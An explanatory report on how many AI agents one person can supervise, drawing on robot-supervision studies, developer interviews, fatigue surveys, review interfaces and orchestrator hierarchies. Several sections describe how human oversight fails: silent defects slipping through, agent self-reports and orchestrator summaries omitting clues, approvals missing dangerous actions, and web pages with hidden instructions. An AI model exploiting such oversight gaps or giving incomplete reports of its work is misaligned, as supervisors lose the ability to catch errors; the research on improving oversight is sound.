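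A higher fan-out doesn't necessarily mean more finished work. A supervisor who spends 5 minutes on each task can handle at most 12 tasks an hour. If a new model did each task in 10 minutes instead of 20, the fan-out would fall from 5 to 3, but the three agents would finish the same 12 tasks an hour.

*Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) describes an experiment in which people competed for prizes by searching mazes with up to 18 simulated robots. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving. People kept only 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, because these stopped at every obstacle. With robots that planned a way around nearby obstacles, they kept 5.1 moving, or 9.1 in mazes with fewer obstacles. In another test, tripling the speed of the simplest robots lowered fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, because they reached the next obstacle sooner.

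### Waiting for attention

The formula assumes that agents need attention at convenient times. In practice, two may finish together, or one may stop without the supervisor noticing. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore added the average waiting time, WT, to the formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1.

If an agent works for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of a person's attention, the fan-out, or the number of such agents one person can supervise, is 5. If the agent also has to wait 5 minutes each time for that attention, the fan-out falls to 3.

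Cummings and Mitchell measured how long drones waited for their operator's attention in an experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on bombing missions and had to change the plans when something unexpected happened. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, but 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed that they needed attention. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting time in sessions with few changes of plan and 72% in sessions with many.

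Allowing for waiting lowered the estimated fan-out by 36–67%, depending on how much the software helped the operator. The smallest reduction came with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Another version warned operators of upcoming busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of what the drones were doing. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

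Supervisors of AI agents have the same problem. The developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed sometimes didn't notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer. The bug agent gave no sign of trouble, though it needed attention as soon as it decided not to look beyond the checkout code. If the developer counts its whole run as neglect time, they will overestimate the fan-out.

Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, distinguish how long a robot can work alone from how long its operator thinks it can. They found that the larger the difference, the further the actual fan-out falls below what the robot's abilities would allow. An operator who trusts a robot too little interrupts it unnecessarily. Olsen and Wood saw this in operators who gave robots short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with longer ones.

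Even without surprises, a supervisor who takes on as many agents as the formula allows is busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators did significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each agent takes up a fifth of the supervisor's time, the formula allows five agents, but only three can run without crossing that threshold, since three keep the supervisor busy 60% of the time and four 80%. Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busier.

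### Switching between agents that affect each other

Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into deciding which robot needs attention, recalling what it was doing, working out what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two parts should take longer as the team grows, because there are more robots to look over and more situations to remember. Adding an agent can therefore increase the interaction time for all the others.

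Operators in one maze experiment took only about 1.7 seconds to switch between robots, but they could see each robot's position on a map. A developer who returns to an agent after half an hour has to recall what they asked for, what the agent has changed and why. If recalling this adds 3 minutes to a 5-minute check, the fan-out of the agent that works for 20 minutes falls from 5 to 3.5. Nobody seems to know how long it really takes. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from mouse clicks which drone an operator had selected, but not when the operator had finished remembering its situation.

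The formula also assumes that the agents are all alike. For mixed teams, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can work alone long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. The developer's three agents might have these times:

| | Works alone for | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agent | 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Bug agent | 20 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Test agent | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |

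The team fails this check because the feature agent and the bug agent together need 25 minutes, so the test agent would wait 10 minutes in every round. Yet all three would take up only 93% of the developer's time. The developer could fix this by visiting the test agent twice per round, once after each of the others. Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, found through mathematics and simulation that the order of visits affects how many robots a person can manage, and that the maximum is never below the fan-out formula's figure. Human operators may manage fewer robots than that because they overlook robots that need them.

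Finally, the formula assumes that the robots' tasks are independent. If two robots have to push a box together, the operator can't deal with one and ignore the other. The developer has the same problem with the discount codes and the sales tax. Three agents form 3 pairs whose work might conflict, while six form 15. If the agents in many of those pairs affect each other's work, doubling the number of agents could more than double the checking.

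### What happened when operators got more robots?

*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) describes an experiment in which twelve people each directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to carry objects out of a maze. Each time a robot reached an object, the operator had to find a city on a map, which stood in for inspecting video. Operators scored a point for each object and lost one for each robot still in the maze at the end.

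The table shows how long a robot spent in each state between visits from the operator. The last column gives an estimate, based on these times, of how many robots were working or receiving attention at any moment.

| Robots | Working alone | With the operator | Waiting | Robots not waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22 seconds | 18 seconds | 9 seconds | 1.6 |
| 4 | 37 seconds | 17 seconds | 27 seconds | 2.7 |
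| 6 | 45 seconds | 16 seconds | 45 seconds | 3.4 |
| 8 | 52 seconds | 16 seconds | 68 seconds | 4.0 |

With eight robots, each one spent half its time waiting. Going from four robots to eight added only 1.3 that weren't waiting.

Operators collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but they collected no more with eight than with six. They also lost more robots with six or eight than with two or four. Overall scores were best with four to six robots. Six would be a reasonable choice if only collecting objects mattered, but four or fewer would be better if the main goal were to avoid losing robots. The right number of AI agents may also be smaller when preventing harm matters more than finishing work.

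Neither version of the formula predicted the best team size. The original gave between 2.5 and 4.3, depending on which team supplied the measurements, and the version with waiting time gave about two. That second figure may be too low, because a waiting robot takes none of the operator's time, and one that waits half the time still does something useful in the other half. But Perkins and colleagues found that both versions gave figures too high for their own study. The formula is therefore less useful for predicting an exact number than for working out what would let one person supervise more agents.

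### How agents can save time and lengthen the queue

An agent that saves the supervisor time on average can still make everyone wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows this with a model in which tasks arrive at random and people either do them by hand or check an AI's work. Most checks are short, but a mistake that gets through takes someone a long time to fix later.

When one person handles randomly arriving tasks in order, a standard formula gives the average wait before work on a task begins. If r tasks arrive per minute, m is the average time a task takes and q is the average of the squared times, then

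average wait = r · q / (2 · (1 − r · m)).

Squaring makes the longest tasks count heavily. Suppose a bug report arrives every 20 minutes on average. If the developer fixes each bug by hand in exactly 10 minutes, a report waits 5 minutes on average. Suppose an agent fixes the bugs instead. Nine times in ten, the developer needs only 4 minutes to check the fix, but one time in ten, a mistake takes 50 minutes to handle. The developer's average time per bug falls from 10 minutes to 8.6, but the average wait rises to almost 12 minutes.

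When other tasks are waiting, each extra minute of checking delays all of them, so a supervisor in the model who wants to reduce total delay has a reason to check less carefully when work is piling up. Less careful checking could make sense for a minor feature, but not for a command that might delete the shop's orders. *Queue & AI* also shows that AI can relieve an overloaded team only if checking plus the expected repairs takes less human time than doing the work by hand.

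Agents can spend less time waiting if they change how they ask for help. The feature agent stopped work until somebody answered its question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person's attention and recommends that they keep working on other parts of the task after asking. They should also keep looking for the answer and withdraw the question if they find it. Agents that work this way may ask more questions but waste less time overall, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how demanding an agent is.

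### How many agents do developers run?

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers in 2026. Eight usually ran three coding sessions at once, and most ran between two and four. The most that each developer had run on their own computer ranged from three to eight, and five developers said their maximum was five. One developer also used a cloud service to hand out small, isolated issues across 20 sessions. That fits the formula, because small issues are quick to check and isolated ones don't affect each other.

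These developers all worked at one research organization within Microsoft, and the researchers had asked for people with extensive experience running more than two sessions, so they were probably running more agents than most people do. Their answers also show how many agents they chose to run, not how many they could supervise well. Many had started a second or third session because they were waiting for the first. One who ran five or six said they were "pretty much always answering questions from the machine", which suggests this was close to their limit.

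Supervisors can't read everything this many agents write. Long and colleagues cite measurements of coding agents producing 34–47 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, while an average adult reads about 5. Three agents writing at once would produce text roughly 19 to 26 times as fast as one person can read it.

Anthropic reported that a single user task leads to about 12 actions by Claude and 3,200 words, the only figure from an AI laboratory in this research. At an average reading speed of 238 words per minute, reading this takes more than 13 minutes. If the agent produced it in 20 minutes, a supervisor who read every word could keep up with only 2.5 agents, without taking any time to think or reply. People who run more than that have to skim, or rely on tests and summaries. Developers using a dashboard that Long and colleagues built ran about one more agent at their busiest, but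 they didn't feel any more in control.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 systems in use across 26 fields. In 68% of them, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The same paper describes two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same level of reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A supervisor therefore can't estimate interaction time from an agent's accuracy alone.

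### Mental fatigue

Supervising agents can also be tiring, which a calculation based on minutes doesn't capture. Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside surveyed 1,488 full-time workers in the United States. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity", which the researchers call "brain fry". People who used several tools or oversaw several agents were most at risk. ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* gives the share as 18% in software development, 26% in marketing and about 9% among managers and leaders.

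Rogelberg (2026) reports in *'AI brain fry' is real* that people whose work with AI required more oversight put in 14% more mental effort and had 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers using up to three AI tools said the tools made them more productive, while those using four or more reported much lower productivity. Gabriella Rosen Kellerman, one of the researchers, said in the interview *AI Brain Fry* that workers with brain fry made 39% more major errors.

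The survey counted AI tools rather than agents, so it doesn't show that people should stop at three agents. Someone might use four chatbots and no agents, or run ten agents in one program. People also judged their own productivity, and those with the most tools may have had the most demanding jobs. The question about fatigue named AI as the cause, so people had to decide whether AI or something else had tired them out. The survey is reasonable evidence that some people find overseeing AI exhausting, but it doesn't show how fatigue changes with each additional agent.

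An eight-month study of a 200-person technology company, led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, also found that AI tools increased employees' workload and burnout. The researchers suggested limiting work with AI to set blocks of the day. For a supervisor, this would mean reviewing several finished tasks together instead of responding to each agent as it stops. The agents would wait longer, but the supervisor would switch tasks less often and could rest between blocks.

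### How to test a stated limit

The management scholar Thomas Davenport has put the number of agents that one person can supervise at "fewer than ten". This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. Under the fan-out formula, one person can supervise ten agents only if each works alone for nine times as long as the supervisor spends on it. An agent that works alone for three hours could therefore need no more than 20 minutes of instruction and checking. This may be unrealistic for changes to a shop's checkout but easy for sorting files, so no single limit is likely to hold for all work.

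An experiment like the one by Crandall and Cummings could test Davenport's limit for a particular kind of work. The same people would supervise 2, 4, 8 and 16 agents on similar tasks in random order. Researchers would plant some errors in the agents' work and a few dangerous actions among their requests, then record how many correct results each person accepted per hour and how many of the errors and dangerous actions got through. If correct results kept increasing beyond ten agents without more errors or dangerous actions getting through, Davenport's limit would be too low for that work. Each session would also have to last a whole working day, because the drone and maze sessions, at 8 to 30 minutes, were too short for fatigue to build up.

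A developer can roughly estimate how many agents they can supervise by recording how long each agent runs and how long its work takes to check, including time spent fixing mistakes found later. They could then add one agent at a time until the amount of correct work stops rising or more mistakes start getting through.

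## Which interfaces help a supervisor, and what do they leave unsolved?

A supervisor with several agents spends much of the day finding out which one needs attention and recalling what it was doing. An interface can reduce this time by showing every agent in one place. Designing an interface that helps the supervisor recognize bad work is harder.

### Five practices for running several agents

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers who had improvised their own interfaces from terminal windows, text files and extra monitors. The researchers grouped what these developers did into five practices (plan, isolate, log, observe and triage) and built a tool, ParallelPilot, to support them.

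Planning starts with deciding which tasks can run at the same time and what each agent has to know. The developers usually chose one main task to follow closely and left others to check later. ParallelPilot analyzes the code and the tickets, which are short written descriptions of tasks. It then draws a graph showing which tasks would change the same file and which need another task's result. For the online shop, the graph should show the overlap between the discount codes and the tax fix. It might still leave out the copy of the tax calculation in the refund code, because no ticket mentions refunds.

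Eleven of the 14 developers divided their code and tasks to isolate their agents, or keep them from interfering with each other's work. One found that when agents overlapped, reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks one after another. But separate working copies of the code wouldn't keep the test agent away from the shop's live database.

Logs make up for gaps in the supervisor's memory. One developer returned to a window and couldn't remember or find what they had asked the agent to do there. Seven developers kept text files of decisions and results, which they also gave to agents as background for later sessions. ParallelPilot keeps such records automatically at three levels of detail: the full record, a medium-length "session memory" and a brief summary.

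Ten of the developers arranged their screens so that they could see all their agents' sessions at once. ParallelPilot's dashboard shows each task as a card under "Done", "Running Now" or "Next", with the files the agent has touched and one line about what it is doing.

Triage means choosing which agent to deal with first. ParallelPilot makes an agent's card turn yellow and blink when the agent needs an answer. In the shop, the feature agent's card would start blinking soon after the agent asked whether a customer may use two codes. The bug agent's card would turn green because the agent had reported that it was finished. Green prompts the developer to inspect the result but does not show that refunds are now wrong.

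### More finished tickets, but no more control

In August 2026, Long and colleagues tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, most of whom had limited experience running agents in parallel. Each developer worked on two small applications, one with ParallelPilot and the other with only the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, and the order varied. Each application had six tickets and a 20-minute limit. Two tickets required changes to the same file, two others depended on each other, and the last two were independent.

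| | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Developers who completed all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents used at once, on average | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "I noticed when agents finished or needed me" (1–7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Mental effort of tracking agents (1–7) | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |
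| Success in redirecting agents (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 |

Developers completed 63% more tickets per minute with ParallelPilot, and they found it much easier to track the agents. The differences in the last two rows could be due to chance.

The test may have understated the gain in speed, since anyone who completed all six tickets had nothing left to do. Six of the eight developers who used ParallelPilot first said they later applied what they had learned from it when working without it. This suggests that some of the benefit comes from the practices themselves. Everyone watched a five-minute video about these practices before using the tool, and no group saw the video without getting the tool.

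But nobody in the experiment had to review code or merge the agents' changes. The researchers checked that each ticket reported as complete had led to a real change in the code, which is much weaker than checking that the change was right. The bug agent's tax fix would probably have passed this check.

Leaving out review also makes the speedup look larger than it would be in ordinary work. At the measured rates, a ticket took 3.7 minutes without ParallelPilot and 2.2 minutes with it. If reviewing and merging each ticket took another 10 minutes, the totals would be 13.7 and 12.2 minutes, and the developer would complete only 12% more tickets in the same time.

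Developers may have felt no more in control because they can know that an agent is stuck without knowing what it did wrong. Asked which setup made the agents' output easier to verify, nine developers saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose working without it. Some also felt less familiar with the work. Two said that checking each session by hand had refreshed their memory of it, and another described "giving up my internal representation" of what the agents were doing. One developer noticed a tendency to keep moving forward instead of inspecting the agents' work closely. These remarks come from a few interviews, and the experiment did not measure how well anyone understood the code.

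### Why people miss mistakes in a trace

A supervisor can check whether finished work is right by looking at the agent's trace. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well this works, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an experimental web agent from Microsoft whose trace lists the plan and every action, with summaries and screenshots.

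In the first study, people ran three tasks at once. They and the agent got the task wrong in 1 of 9 completed attempts to put a pizza in a shopping cart, 5 of 10 attempts to list every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes.

The mistakes were small but changed the result. For six people, the agent couldn't find the aquarium's youth price and estimated it instead. Only three of them noticed, and none of those three got the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the trace showed three items in the cart when there were two, and the person believed the trace.

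Nine of the 12 people found the text, plans or screenshots too long, repetitive or hard to interpret. Most of a trace has no bearing on whether the answer is right. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 web agent runs and found that a run averaged about 12 steps, only three of which contained information needed to check the answer. A person reading the full trace has to pick out those three from steps such as page loads, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

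According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 72% of failed runs contained evidence contradicting the error before they failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

But people seldom read everything. In interviews cited by *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) cites research in which people accepted an AI's output when checking it seemed to take more effort than it was worth. Of the software practitioners surveyed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. That is a sensible way to save time, but it depends on recognizing which work is risky, and a one-cent rounding fix doesn't look risky.

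A summary of the process is quicker to read, but it can hide a mistake in one step. "Looked up the ticket prices, multiplied by four visits and compared the total with the annual pass" describes a sound method, but it reads the same whether the agent found the youth price or guessed it. Likewise, the bug agent could truthfully report that it corrected the rounding and that all the existing tests passed. The report would reveal the problem only if it mentioned that the agent never searched for other copies of the calculation, and an agent that didn't think to search is unlikely to mention that.

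### Faster checking, but the same number of errors caught

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three shorter displays by hand. The Flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The Citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification listed the requirements the answer had to meet, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that the family would bring no guests. People then judged whether the agent's answers were right.

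| | Flowchart | Citation | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers judged correctly | 39% | 52% | 65% |
| Right answers judged correctly | 92% | 83% | 100% |
| Average time per answer | 391 seconds | 390 seconds | 525 seconds |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. The Flowchart seemed to encourage this mistake, called overreliance, the most. The Specification drew attention to the result instead, but some people found it confusing without seeing the process, and they opened the full trace more often. The comparison is only suggestive because each display came with different tasks, and the Flowchart tasks may have been harder.

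The third study tested a display that combined the Specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the person to the step or screenshot that supported it. Twelve new people judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong.

People took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject a wrong answer with the new display, compared with 271 with the ordinary trace. Their overall accuracy did not differ meaningfully (77% with the new display and 73% with the trace). The published figures imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so the difference in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that people rejected when using the trace.

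When people missed an error, they were also more confident with the new display than with the ordinary trace, averaging 4.8 versus 3.6 on a scale from 1 to 7. Both the time saved and the extra confidence are uncertain because the study had so few people, and the margin of error for time includes no saving.

The researchers suspect that the green check marks contributed to this confidence. They had based the marks on the agent's own trace, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed it as met. People could find the evidence faster, but much of it was the agent's own account of its work. People also tended to check parts that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere.

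A list of assumptions could help more than the check marks. If the developer read "Assumed that only the checkout code calculates sales tax", they might remember the refunds. But a person or another AI model would have to notice that the bug agent had made this assumption.

Zhang and colleagues' system, HANSEL, relies less on the agent's description. It reopens the web pages the agent used, restores its filters and searches, and highlights the evidence. In one run, the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, and a person could see the wrong location on the page and correct it there. In a test with 14 people, HANSEL reduced the average time to reach a correct answer from 168 seconds to 130 and raised participants' confidence from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent's answer was wrong, people gave the right one 68% of the time with HANSEL and 61% without it. Overall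 accuracy was 82% with HANSEL and 75% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Even a system like HANSEL can show only what the agent looked at. A version for code would not display the refund file, because the bug agent never opened it. HANSEL also uses an AI model to choose the pages, and the model missed about 14% of those that people had marked as evidence.

### Changing the agent's course

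An interface can also let a supervisor influence the work before it is finished. Magentic-UI offers three main ways to do this (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025).

First, the supervisor can edit the plan. An orchestrator writes it as a list of steps in ordinary language, and work begins only after the supervisor accepts it. If the bug agent worked this way, the developer could add a step to search for other code that calculates tax. Adding it takes a few seconds and could save a long repair later. Mozannar and colleagues interviewed the 12 people from the first study of traces. Seven had edited plans to add their own preferences, though three were disappointed when the agent didn't incorporate their changes.

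Second, the supervisor can take over. Magentic-UI shows the agent's browser and lets the supervisor pause the agent, click or type on the page, and hand control back. People did this to correct errors, and some wanted to enter sensitive information themselves. Four also wanted to return to an earlier step, change it and let the agent continue from there, because they often noticed mistakes only after the agent had moved on.

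A supervisor has to watch the agent to take over at the right moment, and a live view can be hard to follow. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites designed to manipulate visitors. Supervising an agent made people less likely to fall for the tricks in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they often stopped it when it did something unexpected. But a screen split between the agent's written plan and its live actions divided their attention. They focused on interpreting the agent's behavior and looked less critically at the website.

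Third, the supervisor can approve consequential actions. The developers of Magentic-UI's agents label each kind of action as always, maybe or never irreversible. The agent can scroll without asking, but it must ask before uploading a file. Clicking a button might be irreversible, so another AI model decides whether that click needs approval. Users can also require approval for every action.

This system makes fewer approval requests, but not always the right ones. Half of the 12 people saw no need to approve adding an item to a cart, while several wanted to approve payments. Four asked for a third option besides approving and rejecting, to tell the agent what to do instead.

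An approval system can also let through a dangerous action that looks routine. If the test agent asks to run its tests, the supervisor and the second AI model may both fail to realize that the first test empties the orders table in the live database. People don't always act on explicit warnings, either. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 56% of developers accepted malicious code from an agent even though a monitor had warned them about it.

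Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in an isolated environment that contains none of the user's passwords, a safeguard that works even when the supervisor isn't paying attention. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent* describes preliminary tests with attacks such as web pages containing hidden instructions. The agent refused some harmful actions or asked the user about them, and the isolation prevented it from completing others.

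Besides asking for approval, Magentic-UI can ask the user for help when its agents get stuck. To test this, Mozannar and colleagues replaced the user with an AI model that was given hints about each task. The share of tasks completed correctly rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, so the improvement didn't come only from guiding the agent. A real supervisor may also know less about a task than the hints provided. And the agent has to detect that it is stuck before it can ask for help, which the bug agent never did.

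*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for steering several agents during long runs, with each agent shown at a desk in a cartoon office. The supervisor can interrupt an agent with a message that redirects it immediately, or edit the task description, which the agent reviews after its current turn. The supervisor can also switch to a stronger model partway through. For example, a developer who remembers the refund code during a run could tell the bug agent to check it without restarting the task.

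Zhao and colleagues tested how well AgentGUI helps people understand a trace. Eight people answered questions about finished runs, such as how long the agent had spent on a task or which files it had produced. With AgentGUI, they took 90 seconds per question and were 93% accurate, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with an existing dashboard. The questions covered what the agent had done, but not whether its work was good enough to accept. The study also didn't test whether people could steer an agent while it was working.

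### What should an interface be judged on?

The four experiments all found that people worked faster, but they differed in whether they measured how many of the agents' mistakes people caught.

| | People | Change in speed | Mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParallelPilot | 16 | 63% more tickets per minute | Not measured |
| Specification linked to the trace | 12 | 15% less time to reject a wrong answer | 13 of 24 with either display |
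| HANSEL | 14 | 22% less time to reach a correct answer | 61% of wrong answers corrected without it, 68% with it |
| AgentGUI | 8 | 38% less time per question | Not measured |

An interface that speeds up work without helping people catch mistakes will let more mistakes through each day. Suppose a developer reviews ten results a day, two of which are wrong, and catches one of the two. If a new dashboard lets them review 63% more results and they still catch half of the mistakes, they will also miss 63% more. To keep missing only one a day, they would have to catch about 69% of the mistakes. The extra output may be worth a few more clumsy features, but if the mistakes can delete customers' data, the number missed matters more than the number of tasks finished.

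Asking people how well they are supervising can't reliably replace counting mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed a check, and sometimes passed the checks despite containing a silent defect. People readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident.

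Recording what people do doesn't show whether they found the defect either. Some people ran general checks that couldn't reveal it, and others saw evidence of it but misinterpreted it. Dissanayake and colleagues therefore distinguish between how attentive people feel, what they do to check the work, and whether they find the defect. An interface can improve how attentive people feel and how they check the work without helping them find the defect.

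A fair test of an interface must include silent defects, because people may catch the visible ones with any interface. It should also count how often people reject good work, since a supervisor who rejected everything would catch every mistake. It should measure the time spent on both review and later repairs. Supervisors' confidence is useful mainly for showing whether they are less sure when they are wrong.

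Researchers could test ParallelPilot with the kinds of planted errors and dangerous requests proposed for testing Davenport's limit. Developers would work on similar tickets with and without the dashboard and merge only the changes they would release to customers.

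## What changes when agents manage and check other agents?

Even with a good dashboard, the supervisor deals with every agent personally. An orchestrator can take over much of this work, from assigning tasks to collecting results, and bring the supervisor only a few questions. One person can then run more agents, because most of them wait for the orchestrator instead of the person, but the person also sees less of what the agents do.

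*Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* (Groth, 2026) describes a company that Groth runs with AI agents and no other staff. Each product has its own orchestrator, an agent that manages the work but builds nothing itself. It gives each bug or feature to an agent with a separate working copy of the code. These agents send their questions to the orchestrator, and new agents review the finished changes. Another orchestrator oversees the rest, follows up on stalled work and sends Groth one summary each morning. Groth still makes the decisions about taste, direction and money.

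The agents merged 478 sets of changes into one app's code in two weeks, and agents working on a second app merged 662 in five days. Spending ten minutes checking each of those 662 would have taken 22 hours a day, so Groth must have left most of the checking to agents. These figures count all merged changes, regardless of quality.

### What no longer reaches the developer

Suppose the developer of the online shop gives all three jobs to an orchestrator. It might have one agent do the discount codes and then the tax fix, and it could answer the feature agent's question within seconds.

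But whether a customer may use two discount codes on one order is a decision about the shop's money. If the orchestrator allows only one code because most shops do, the developer may first learn of the rule from an annoyed customer.

The orchestrator also rewrites the developer's instructions. "Fix the sales tax" might reach the bug agent as "Correct the rounding in the checkout's tax calculation". The bug agent does exactly what it was told, and the refunds are wrong because of an instruction the developer never saw. The bug agent then reports that it changed one file and the existing tests passed, but the orchestrator may shorten this to "Sales tax fixed". The summary omits that only one file changed, which was the one clue that might have made the developer think of the refund code.

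*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes how information is lost between agents. A single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one place, while agents in a team have to compress their information into messages. Whoever sets up an orchestrator has to decide how it combines results, whether it may overrule an agent, what it keeps from one round to the next, and when it should stop.

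The developer could set rules for what the orchestrator must pass on without summarizing. For example, every question about prices or customers' money could go to the developer, and every report could include the files changed and the assumptions made. Each rule would take up some of the time the orchestrator saves the developer.

### When a team does worse than one agent

Kim, Gu and colleagues compared five ways of organizing agents. The first used a single agent. In the second, several agents worked separately and a program joined their results without comparing them. In the third, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In the fourth, agents debated as equals. The fifth combined an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

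The researchers tested these structures with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of work, in 260 combinations. They kept the tools and instructions the same and gave every structure the same total reasoning budget, so four agents had to share what a single agent could use alone. The table gives the average share of tasks completed for three of the structures.

| | One agent | Separate agents | Orchestrator and agents |
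|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Searching the web | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 17% | 28% |

Adding an orchestrator and more agents nearly doubled success in financial analysis but halved it in Minecraft. Averaged across all tasks and team structures, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent.

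The traces suggest why. In a financial task, one agent could study news about regulation while a second read company filings and a third looked at operations, and none of them needed the others' results until the orchestrator combined them. In Minecraft, each step depended on the one before. To make a wall, an agent working alone looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. With a team, the orchestrator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages used up reasoning that the team needed for the task.

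Agents that debated as equals did best at searching the web (35%) and at office tasks (66%), though by small margins. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they use one another like tools, with clear requests and answers, but struggle when they have to work as long-lived equals. The two findings are compatible because the debating agents discussed a single short task.

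Kim, Gu and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent completes more than about 45% of the tasks. The rule fits the software and Minecraft results but not the office tasks, where debate helped even though a single agent already completed 63% of them. The researchers treat the estimate behind the rule as a tendency because it rests on only six kinds of work.

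Agents working alone forgot or ignored something they had already established at a rate of 16–25%, and an orchestrator reduced this to 8%. An orchestrator could also reduce such mistakes in the shop if any agent had mentioned the refund code. The paper reports that separate agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times and agents under an orchestrator 4.4 times, but these figures are estimates of the extra work that poor coordination causes, not counts of failed tasks. Teams failed roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent.

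In a smaller test on web searches, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator beat teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers, whichever company's models they used. A supervisor who can afford only a few runs of an expensive model may therefore do better to use them for the workers than for the orchestrator.

The fixed budget limits how far these results apply, because it averaged only 4,800 tokens per task and a supervisor who adds agents usually pays for more computing as well. Even the strongest of the nine models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are more than a year old. Each combination of model and structure attempted only 20 software tasks and 20 command-line tasks.

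### Getting agents to try different ideas

A better-organized team can do much more with the same model. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems from a set of research-level mathematics questions. Independent agents solved 8 (35%), a team of four solved 13 (57%), and an organization that worked in phases solved 18 (78%).

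The researchers explain the difference with "idea basins", lines of reasoning that a simple system of agents settles into and doesn't leave. Collaboration can make this worse, because agents that work together tend to converge on the same idea too early. In the phased organization, agents explore alternatives first, and then a team checks each promising answer.

A simple calculation shows how much separate exploration could be worth. Suppose there are four ways to attack a problem, each with a 30% chance of working regardless of whether the others do. If four agents all take the same route, they succeed 30% of the time. If each takes a different one, at least one succeeds

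1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

of the time. The team gains from this only if it can recognize which of its four answers is right, so exploring widely isn't much use without good checking. The phased organization did both, and the three totals can't show how much each contributed. With 23 problems, they also leave a good deal of room for luck.

The developer could use the same idea to look for copies of the tax calculation. If three agents share notes from the start, the first one to find the checkout code may draw the other two to it. They would have a better chance of finding the copies if one started at the checkout, another at the refund page and a third at the monthly tax report.

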